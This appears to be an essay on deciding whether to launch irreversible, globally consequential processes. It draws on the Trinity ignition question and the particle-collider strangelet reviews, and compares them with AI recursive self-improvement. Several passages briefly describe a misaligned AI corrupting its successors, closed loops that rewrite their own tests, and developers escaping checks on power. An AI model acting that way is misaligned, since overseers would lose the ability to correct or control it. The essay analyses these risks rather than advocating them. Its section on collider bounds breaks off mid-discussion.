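# Deciding whether to launch a globally consequential and possibly irreversible AI process

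## What a launch decision is and why self-improving AI may need one

A launch decision is a choice to start or forbid a process that could affect everyone and might be irreversible. People have faced a few such decisions. In the 1940s, physicists building the first atomic bomb asked whether its explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Decades later, critics of two particle colliders, at Brookhaven in the United States and at CERN near Geneva, asked whether the collisions could create something that would destroy the Earth. The newest candidate is the decision whether to let AI systems design and train their own successors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called it "maybe the biggest decision or scariest thing to do" in an interview that Futurism's *Risky Business* quoted.

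In each case, a process is ready or nearly ready to start. Few people understand it well enough to judge the danger, and most of them helped to build it. The worst outcome would affect people who have never heard of the project, and nobody could undo it. Someone must still decide whether to start the process, and delaying that decision means not starting it for now.

A launch decision concerns a hazard that, unlike an asteroid impact, exists only if someone starts it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that people can avoid any danger from colliders by not turning them on. But refusing to launch an AI process could also delay its benefits. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a sharp acceleration of AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. The paper's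 co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as prominent academic critics of the race between such companies.

A launch decision rests on a go/no-go review, in which people examine the risks beforehand. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) describes a well-documented failure of such a review, in the hours before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied elastic seals for the booster rockets, knew that the seals might fail in the cold, and the forecast for launch time was below freezing. They argued for hours against launching. Their managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but overruled them after NASA officials objected. The launch went ahead even though the review had identified the danger. Price adds that everyone at least knew whose job it was to get the Challenger decision right, whereas in 2023 no institution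 had that job for AI.

Reviewers mostly examine a safety argument, which uses theory, modelling, data and calculation to try to show that a process is safe. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the measured positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, and then calculates the probability of a collision. A flaw at any step can make that probability unreliable, even if it is very small.

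### Reach, irreversibility and probability

Global reach, irreversibility, and a very low or unknown probability can each occur without the other two, but people who discuss these cases tend to conflate them.

Ord and colleagues recount that for nine years the standard libraries of the programming language Java contained a search routine that failed on very large lists. Programs all over the world relied on those libraries, so the bug had global reach. But the routine failed predictably once a list was long enough, and programmers could fix the code.

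The loss of the space shuttle Challenger was irreversible but local, killing the seven people on board. The risk of losing a shuttle was also not especially small. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about one in 100.

A house fire does local damage, and the owner can usually rebuild. Ord and colleagues argue that an extra one-in-a-million chance of such a fire deserves no special study, but that the same extra chance certainly does when a billion lives are at stake.

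The distinction matters in practice because each property creates a different problem for whoever decides. Global reach raises the question of who may accept a risk on behalf of strangers. Irreversibility rules out learning by trial and error, so the whole review must happen before launch. When the probability is tiny or unknown, nobody can check it against experience, so the decision must rest entirely on the safety argument.

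AI companies' own rules do not always make these distinctions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest tracking for capabilities whose harms would be, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable", so a harm that is instantaneous but repairable can meet that criterion. The framework also sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which includes many events that would be terrible but would not threaten everyone.

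### Self-improvement and its degrees

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument that AI could improve itself. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that human survival depended on building the first such machine early, but added that it must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

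The process is now called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but writers disagree about how much the term covers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes gains that soon fizzle out. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. In the broad sense, the launch has arguably already happened, since *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design among the weak improvement loops now running. The narrow sense is the useful one for a launch decision, with RSI meaning that AI systems design and train more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human direction.

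Short of that there are degrees, and what separates them is the work left to people.

In assisted research, AI helps human researchers. It writes code, suggests settings or analyses results, and a person reviews each change.

In delegated research, people choose the studies and AI runs them. Anthropic describes one such project from April 2026, in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

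In a closed loop, AI chooses a change to try, tests it and adopts it in its successor without needing a person's approval. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote of this stage, "We are not there yet", although AI was by then writing most of the company's code.

OpenAI's milestones follow a similar progression. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company said it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company also said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The researcher would set its own research questions with less human supervision, which places it somewhere between delegated research and a closed loop.

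Progress at one degree is weak evidence about the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from 2026, separates the claims that AI can assist research, that better AI improves this assistance, and that the research can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two. There is also little published research on closed loops. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that in nearly all of them an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcome. They also warn that outsiders know only what the leading companies choose to publish about their own practice.

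Chen and colleagues also distinguish systems that improve against a fixed outside test, such as a proof checker, from systems that rewrite the test as well. Anyone with a fixed test can check whether the system improved. A closed loop that rewrites its own test has no fixed outside standard, so a reviewer who approved the first round would have no assurance about what "better" will mean in the tenth.

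There may also be no single moment of launch. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes an explosion as having a discrete trigger and a point of no return, but it also reports AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's view that a slow ramp-up is more likely, which could give people time to intervene. Even a sharp threshold might be hard to see. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold where a small gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. No particular level of intelligence marks that point, and current evaluations do not show how a gain in research ability affects later development. If that is right, a rule triggered by crossing the threshold will probably take effect too late. The rule would have to apply to a step that people can observe,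 such as no longer requiring human approval for changes to the next model, and there could be many such steps in quick succession.

### How self-improving AI differs from the physics cases

The people who reviewed the colliders had a specific event to assess. For a microscopic black hole to destroy the Earth, it would have to form, survive and absorb matter fast enough, and physicists could use theory and observation to assess each step. They also claimed probabilities close to zero. CERN's physicists published no figure for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a figure is a risk bound, which is an upper limit on a probability rather than an estimate of it, so it would still be correct if the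 true probability were zero.

For RSI there is neither a well-specified mechanism nor a claimed probability near zero.

The mechanism exists in outline. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce and that workforce builds better AI systems. Diminishing returns push against it, as do limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that simply take time. Their model of the contest between the loop and diminishing returns is short enough to state. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective amount of research labour, and suppose that

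dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ reflects how much extra labour helps and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β. Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and fades if it is below.

The outcome then depends on r. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. With the averages of the underlying figures (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in roughly a year and a half. But the 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1, so the equation can produce either an explosion or a slowdown with values that the data allow. The equation also leaves out limits on computing power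 and data. Chan and colleagues concede that a precise working definition of an intelligence explosion is "tricky and remains an area for future work".

Ord shows that even the shape of the growth depends on the equation one picks. If dA/dt equals A log(A), growth eventually outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed for each cycle of the self-improvement loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. A large training run can now take three months or more, so whether developers can improve systems without repeating one affects how much warning a reviewer would get between generations.

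These arguments concern the speed of AI progress, and further steps are needed to get from speed to harm. Ord worries that a single misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with its developers' intentions, could corrupt all its successors, and that large jumps in capability would leave society no chance to learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. Chan and colleagues add that whoever controls the process could escape the usual checks on power. These are plausible ways for disaster to happen, but Chan and colleagues offer no calculation that leads from the feedback loop to any of them, so a reviewer has no series of steps to refute, as there was in the physicists' case.

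Price writes that the claimed chances of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies.

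Many of the numbers in circulation measure something other than the chance that the process goes wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of over 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. His estimate covers only whether the process starts.

Price argues that a risk can be reviewed even without an objective probability, because the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials and decision-makers who cannot avoid a choice must work with experts' rough judgements. This seems right, but the lack of a probability changes the reviewer's task. Reviewers of a collider start from a very small estimated probability of catastrophe and ask whether to trust it, but RSI has no such estimate, so somebody would first have to construct the safety argument.

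### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how launch decisions are made and how one about self-improving AI might go, including case records, formal analysis and error rates. Case records, which are the reports and recollections from past reviews, can show who decided and on what grounds. They cannot prove that the reviewers were careful enough, because no one would be alive to read them if the catastrophe had happened. Formal analysis establishes what follows from assumptions about probability and value, but people have to supply those assumptions. Error rates, such as the share of papers that journals retract or of drug doses that hospital staff get wrong, give a rough idea of how often trained people make mistakes, but in work quite unlike the safety review of a new kind of experiment.

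Court rulings show whether outsiders can force a review and which decision-makers judges will not interfere with, but a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction is not a finding that the experiment is safe. Surveys record what the public or experts expect and would tolerate, but they don't establish whether the respondents are right or whether anyone has consented. Measurements of AI systems show how much research work the systems can do under given conditions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) caution that the most common of these measurements, capability benchmarks, may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice or whether human oversight can keep pace with it.

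## Case record: the atmospheric ignition question and the Trinity test

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. Three years earlier, some of the physicists who would build the bomb had asked whether such an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They answered the question themselves, in secret, and went ahead. Their physics has held up well, but there is much less record of how anyone decided it was good enough.

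### From Berkeley to the desert

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley, California, to study whether they could build a bomb powered by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller was already thinking about a stronger weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei fuse. He asked whether the same heat might also make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Hans Bethe, who was in the room, described the scene in a 1991 interview. The science writer John Horgan published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

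Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. They met at Compton's holiday house in Michigan, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). By Compton's later account, they concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite. They did not stop work in the meantime. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they thought they had to continue while they tried to quantify the risk, because German scientists might be building a bomb for Hitler.

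Meanwhile, Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He found it "incredibly unlikely". Bethe recalled that Teller soon agreed, and that Oppenheimer did too after returning from seeing Compton.

Compton was harder to satisfy. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that Compton used the danger as one of his main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory. At that laboratory, Los Alamos, Teller assigned the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski, and the two apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. But the experiments did not happen, and Wiescher and Langanke point out that before the test nobody had data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out ignition.

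By July 1945 other pressures were determining the test date. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, describes international politics, security and safety as competing priorities in the timetable. President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and whether he had a working bomb mattered to those talks. Shortly before the explosion, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues bets on whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension and said he worried only that the bomb would fizzle. James Conant, a senior science administrator, was watching, and the flash was so bright and lasted so long that he first thought the air had caught fire.

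### Why the air does not burn

Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other and never come close enough to fuse at ordinary temperatures. If the air is hot enough, some pairs collide so hard that they fuse despite this repulsion, forming a magnesium nucleus and a light, fast alpha particle. The reaction releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times more than a chemical reaction between two molecules. The alpha particles hit neighbouring nuclei and heat them, so more pairs might fuse, and the burning could in principle spread.

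Hot air also loses energy. At these temperatures, electrons have come loose from their atoms and emit X-rays whenever they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. If fusion produces heat faster than radiation removes it, the hot region grows hotter and ignites its surroundings. If radiation is faster, the region cools, fewer nuclei fuse, and the cooling speeds up until the reaction stops. The air is therefore safe if energy losses exceed production at every temperature it could reach.

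After the war, many scientists wrote to Bethe asking why stars can burn if air and water cannot. He replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946. Bethe (1946) explained that the Sun is so large that its radiation takes a very long time to escape, so its centre stays hot. A bomb heats only a small volume, and the radiation quickly leaves it.

### The calculation of 1946

The fullest surviving version of the safety argument is Los Alamos report LA-602, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Popular accounts sometimes get this wrong. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, for instance, puts the report six months before Trinity, which would make it the go/no-go review itself. LA-602 may well repeat the reasoning of 1945, but it cannot show what anyone had calculated,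 or how carefully, by the morning of the test.

The three physicists first worked out how fast fusion would heat the air. For each nitrogen nucleus, the rate of energy production is

P = ½ N⟨σv⟩Q

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10¹⁹), *v* is the relative speed of two nuclei, and *Q* is the energy from each fusion. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds present at a given temperature, and the factor of one half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. The difficult quantity is σ, the cross-section, which is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Since nobody had measured it, the physicists assumed that every pair of nuclei that touched would fuse. That gave a cross-section of 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, and a production rate of

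P ≈ 0.42 √T MeV per microsecond

with the temperature *T* also in MeV. (One MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees.) At 10 MeV, each nucleus would yield about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

They then calculated the radiation losses and divided them by the energy production to get a ratio they called the safety factor. The air cools whenever this ratio is above 1. They found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature, but fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at around 10 MeV. They called this fall disquieting. If the true production rate had been 60% higher than they assumed, or the losses 40% lower, the argument would have failed at that temperature.

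The figure of 1.6 is less alarming than it looks, mainly because no bomb could have brought the air to that temperature. The alpha particles travel a long way before they stop, so a burning region would have to be more than 100 metres across to keep their energy inside. To heat that much air to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to fission something like a thousand tonnes of material completely, whereas the Trinity device contained a few kilograms of plutonium. The calculation also deliberately set every doubtful quantity to exaggerate the danger, and it left out the energy that X-rays would take from electrons by colliding with them on the way out of a large enough volume of hot air. Konopinski and his colleagues thought that this effect alone would make a chain reaction impossible.

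Bethe's article started instead from the temperatures that a bomb produces. Most of a bomb's weight is inert material, which absorbs much of the heat, so the air around it reaches only about a million degrees. The danger point in LA-602 is about 100,000 times higher, and the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees. Even at that temperature, the carbon in the Sun would take millions of years to burn up. Bethe acknowledged that the comparison with stars relied on internal temperatures that astronomers had derived from theory, and he treated it only as supporting evidence.

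These are two different arguments for the same conclusion, and an error in one would not necessarily invalidate the other. But the last page of LA-602 is more cautious than its opening summary. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that the air might conceivably burn in some less simple way that they had not analysed, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

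### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in this story, about three in a million, comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, and does not appear in the report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Compton told her it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporizing the Earth above that number. The calculated figure came out slightly lower, and the work continued.

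Buck's number has itself suffered in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe wrote in 1976 that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he said that Compton had kept worrying because he never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If that is right, it is hard to see which calculation could have produced a figure just under Compton's limit.

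LA-602 partly supports Bethe. It compares two rates of energy flow and contains no probability of catastrophe. Getting from a safety factor of 1.6 to a chance of three in a million would require judging how likely the assumed rates were to be wrong, and by how much. No known document from before the test records such a judgement.

Still, Bethe's denial is stronger than the rest of the evidence allows. Teller also remembered a probability. He told Web of Stories that later work had raised an "assurance of one in a million" to practical certainty. In October 1945, three months after the test, he wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts" at Trinity. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the earlier risk sound larger. Shortly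 after the war, according to Time, Bethe himself told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". He later called it "impossible". *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reproduces a comment by the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein, who suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been in 1945.

Part of the disagreement is about what the probability describes. Bethe was talking about nature, where nitrogen either can sustain a reaction or cannot. A probability can also describe how far people should trust a calculation, and some doubt was reasonable in 1945 because the key cross-section had not been measured. A threshold like Compton's is meaningful if it refers to this second kind of probability, whether or not it is a good decision rule. But the only evidence that he set one is a magazine interview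 published fourteen years after the test, and the documents cannot settle whether he did.

### Later checks

Bethe had written in 1946 that a detailed review would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb. A similar review took place in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, when Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the ignition calculation from first principles. According to Wellerstein, they found some better methods and reached essentially the same answer. TheAI-free precaution was sensible because bomb designers could overlook a nuclear reaction, as they did before the Castle Bravo test of 1954. In 1942 Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted the missing cross-sections measured, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory did not build an accelerator to measure them until the early 1950s, too late to inform the Trinity test. The cross-sections proved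 smaller than the figure in LA-602, so the assumption had been pessimistic.

The public argument began in November 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air and the oceans. He cited Buck's figure of three in a million. Bethe wrote his flat denial in reply. Dudley conceded some points but proposed new ways a reaction might run away, including fusion of ordinary hydrogen in the sea. The *Bulletin*'s editor closed the exchange by noting that such fusion would need conditions like those inside the Sun.

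The government had asked the Livermore weapons laboratory for its own answer. The laboratory's director reported new computer calculations in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). His staff simulated a 375-megaton explosion in the air, about seven times the largest ever set off, and made nitrogen far more reactive than it is. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. They then simulated a sea with over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, and the reaction died out there too. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible". He had better grounds for saying so than anyone had in 1945, because physicists had since measured how nitrogen nuclei react.

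In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979), the Livermore physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood asked what conditions would allow a nuclear detonation to spread. They concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain one "under any circumstances". Igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of some 20 million megatons.

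This is about as strong as a safety argument can be, and it leaves little doubt that the Trinity test could not have ignited the air. But the people who approved the test did not necessarily know this as well as Weaver and Wood did. Wiescher and Langanke's re-examination supports the more modest claim that Bethe had good theoretical reasons in 1945 for thinking the air would not ignite, but no measurements to check them against.

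### Who could have said no

The ignition review had strengths. A member of the team raised the danger, and his colleagues took it seriously enough to calculate whether it was real. By 1946 at the latest, they were writing down their assumptions and choosing pessimistic ones. But as a procedure for deciding whether to launch, much of it depended on chance.

Few people knew of the question. The Berkeley group, Compton and Konopinski did, and by July 1945 enough people at the test site knew for Fermi's joke to make sense. Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote about the episode in *The Doomsday Machine*, found no evidence that the scientists told civilian leaders about it. Hitler seems to have been better informed on this point than Truman. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control,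 and that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a "glowing star". Inside Science attributes Germany's retreat from the bomb largely to logistics, so the warning probably changed little.

In 1942 Compton and Oppenheimer could have halted the work or insisted on measurements first. By 1945 the decision to fire belonged to the army and ultimately the president, and neither Bethe nor Teller describes anyone whose job was to stop the test if the ignition argument looked weak. Compton had weighed the end of the world against defeat by the Nazis, so Germany's surrender in May removed one of his reasons for going on. Neither Bethe nor Teller mentions anyone reexamining the ignition question after that.

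Historians can point to little written on the question before the test besides the unpublished report of 1943. No public document from before 16 July 1945 both sets out the safety argument with its margin of error and names the person who accepted it. If the argument had been wrong in a way people survived, an inquiry would have struggled to establish who had relied on what.

Secrecy explains much of this, and it kept out the people most likely to find a mistake. Even in the 1950s, the experimenters who measured the cross-sections at Oak Ridge were not told why they were needed. LA-602 stayed secret until 1973 according to Batzel, or 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke. After the war, when outsiders could ask questions, some did. In early 1946 Percy Bridgman, who won that year's Nobel Prize in physics, wrote to Bethe about the planned underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear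 physics, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe was "exceedingly weak". He also feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that scientists had been careless with such a danger.

Secrecy also excluded the people who lived near the test site. The fallout drifted over eastern New Mexico, where about 65,000 people lived in the counties most at risk. The organizers had a limited understanding of fallout and paid little attention to its effects on local people. Studies decades later estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers.

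## Case record: the safety reviews of particle colliders

The physicists at Trinity raised and answered the danger in secret, but the argument about particle colliders began in public. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner about black holes at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, where Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. The theoretical physicist Frank Wilczek replied and brought up another worry, a hypothetical kind of particle called a strangelet. He compared strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. That month the *Sunday Times* in London ran an article headed "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

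Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the possible disasters. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) concluded that evidence, theory or both ruled out every scenario, and saw no reason to delay the collider. At CERN, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) examined the strangelet question separately in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They tried to use observations to set a limit on the risk, without relying on theories of what happens inside a collision. RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000.

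### The three feared events

Vacuum decay would be the worst of the three. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. If our state is not the one with the lowest energy, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a lower-energy state. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

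Busza and colleagues did not think that theory alone could firmly exclude this, so they used evidence from cosmic rays, which include fast atomic nuclei that sometimes collide in space. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated how many such collisions had happened near enough, and long enough ago, for a bubble to have reached us by now. The panel updated the figure to about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned at RHIC over ten years. Gold is far rarer than iron in cosmic rays, but even counting only very heavy nuclei, the panel bounded the risk at 2 × 10⁻²⁶. This argument needs little theory, but its weakness is that a bubble that reached us would have left nobody to observe it.

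A black hole would be dangerous if it swallowed matter faster than it lost energy. The panel thought that RHIC could not make one because gravity between particles is too weak. On a scale where 1 means as strong as the nuclear force, they put gravity's quantum effects in a RHIC collision at 10⁻³⁴ and its classical effects at 10⁻²². But the inputs they listed for the classical figure give about 3 × 10⁻³³. The error, which was still in the revised report, overstates the classical effects by a factor of about 10¹¹. Because it exaggerates the danger, it does not weaken the panel's conclusion.

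The panel spent most of its effort on strangelets. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that such matter might nevertheless be more stable than ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet had a negative charge, it would attract the nearest nucleus and absorb it. The larger object would have a positive charge at first, but it would capture electrons until it was negative again, and then attract another nucleus. Dar and colleagues calculated that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually turn the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would instead collect a cloud of electrons and sit in the collider wall like an unusual atom.

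This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do damage, gold collisions produced such a lump, and the lump were negatively charged. The panel gave theoretical reasons to doubt each condition. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, commenting in *Nature* that year, wanted more than theory. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, quotes their remark that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, "just isn't enough to assuage our fears of this total disaster". They thought cosmic rays could provide that reassurance.

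### What the Moon's survival proves

The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its surface directly. Some of them are iron nuclei, which collide with iron in the surface. If collisions between heavy nuclei could make dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago. It has not, so such strangelets must be rare or impossible.

To get a number from this, let *p* be the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, *R* the number of collisions at RHIC, and *M* the number of similar collisions on the Moon during its lifetime. A strangelet may be less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC, so let *s* be the ratio of those two chances. The Moon should then have produced about *pMs* dangerous strangelets. Since it is still there, *pMs* is probably not much above 1, which limits the risk at RHIC:

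pR ≲ R / (M × s)

The factor *s* accounts for the difference in speed between particles produced at RHIC and on the Moon. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a new particle can come out almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and most of what comes out keeps moving fast. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up in the lunar soil before it could stop. The panel assumed that collisions produce at least some strangelets moving at nearly the speed of the target nucleus, so some of those produced on the Moon would be slow. Under the least favourable version of this assumption that it considered, the panel set *s* at 10⁻⁶.

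The result also depends on which lunar collisions count as similar to RHIC's. Busza and colleagues analyzed four possibilities, using "gold" to mean any very heavy nucleus. The lower energies are those of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

| Collisions that count as similar | Number on the Moon in 5 billion years | Bound on disaster in RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energies | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
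| Iron on iron, RHIC energies | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, lower energies | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energies | 2 × 10¹⁷ | none |

The panel preferred the strongest bound, in the top row, although the collisions most like RHIC's own give no bound. They thought that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. Both judgements may well be right, but they come from theory, and the argument from the Moon was attractive because it seemed to make theory unnecessary.

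Dar and colleagues had also noticed that the Moon's survival would not show RHIC was safe if strangelets were produced only at rest relative to the collision's centre of mass. Every strangelet made on the Moon would then be moving too fast to survive, even though those made at RHIC might. The team therefore considered collisions in space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet nearly head-on, as particles do in a collider.

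Dar and colleagues estimated that over 10 billion years such encounters would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* slow strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would start with about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them. A strangelet that consumed its star would release enough energy to look like a supernova. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae in a thousand years, and the team reasoned that astronomers would have noticed if an unknown process were increasing that number by half. On that reasoning, *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹, which puts the bound on the probability of disaster over RHIC's ten years at 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. The team also gave a bound a hundred times weaker, in case strangelets consume stars very slowly.

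This argument resolves the problem about speed but assumes that strangelets last for millions of years, until the gas around them forms a star. A strangelet that lasted only a ten-millionth of a second would decay harmlessly in space, but one made at RHIC could stop inside the surrounding material and start to grow. Wagner and Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, corresponded with the panel about this possibility. In their revised report, Busza and colleagues accepted the possibility and conceded that on worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

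*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) examined other ways in which the bounds could fail. The panel had called the speed assumption that defeats the lunar bound "bizarre", but Kent pointed out that the bound fails just as completely without it if only collisions between gold nuclei make dangerous strangelets. The stellar bound depends heavily on the maximum speed at which a strangelet survives a collision. Dar and colleagues had set this at a tenth of the speed of light by analogy with ordinary nuclei. Strangelets might also react harmlessly with the hydrogen that fills space but dangerously with the heavier nuclei found on Earth. Kent also considered positively charged strangelets, which are harmless in a collider wall but might start a runaway reaction inside the Sun if a spacecraft carried recycled detector parts there.

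Some of these possibilities are far-fetched, and most of them damage only one of the two bounds. A short lifetime does not weaken the lunar argument, because a strangelet that was slow on the Moon would have as much time to react as one at RHIC. The stellar argument still holds if gold and iron behave differently, because Dar and colleagues counted only very heavy nuclei. For both bounds to fail, strangelets would need two such properties at once, besides existing and being negatively charged. Busza and colleagues also noted that a gap in a bound does not make a strangelet any more likely. Kent replied to this kind of point that scientists normally ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, but that here even a one-in-a-million chance of error matters. A bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ is credible only if the chance of error in every assumption behind it is almost that small, and neither group had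 tried to estimate that chance.

### A factor of a hundred million

The bounds in the table come from the panel's revised report. The bounds in the first draft were ten times weaker, and the panel made an obvious mistake in describing them.

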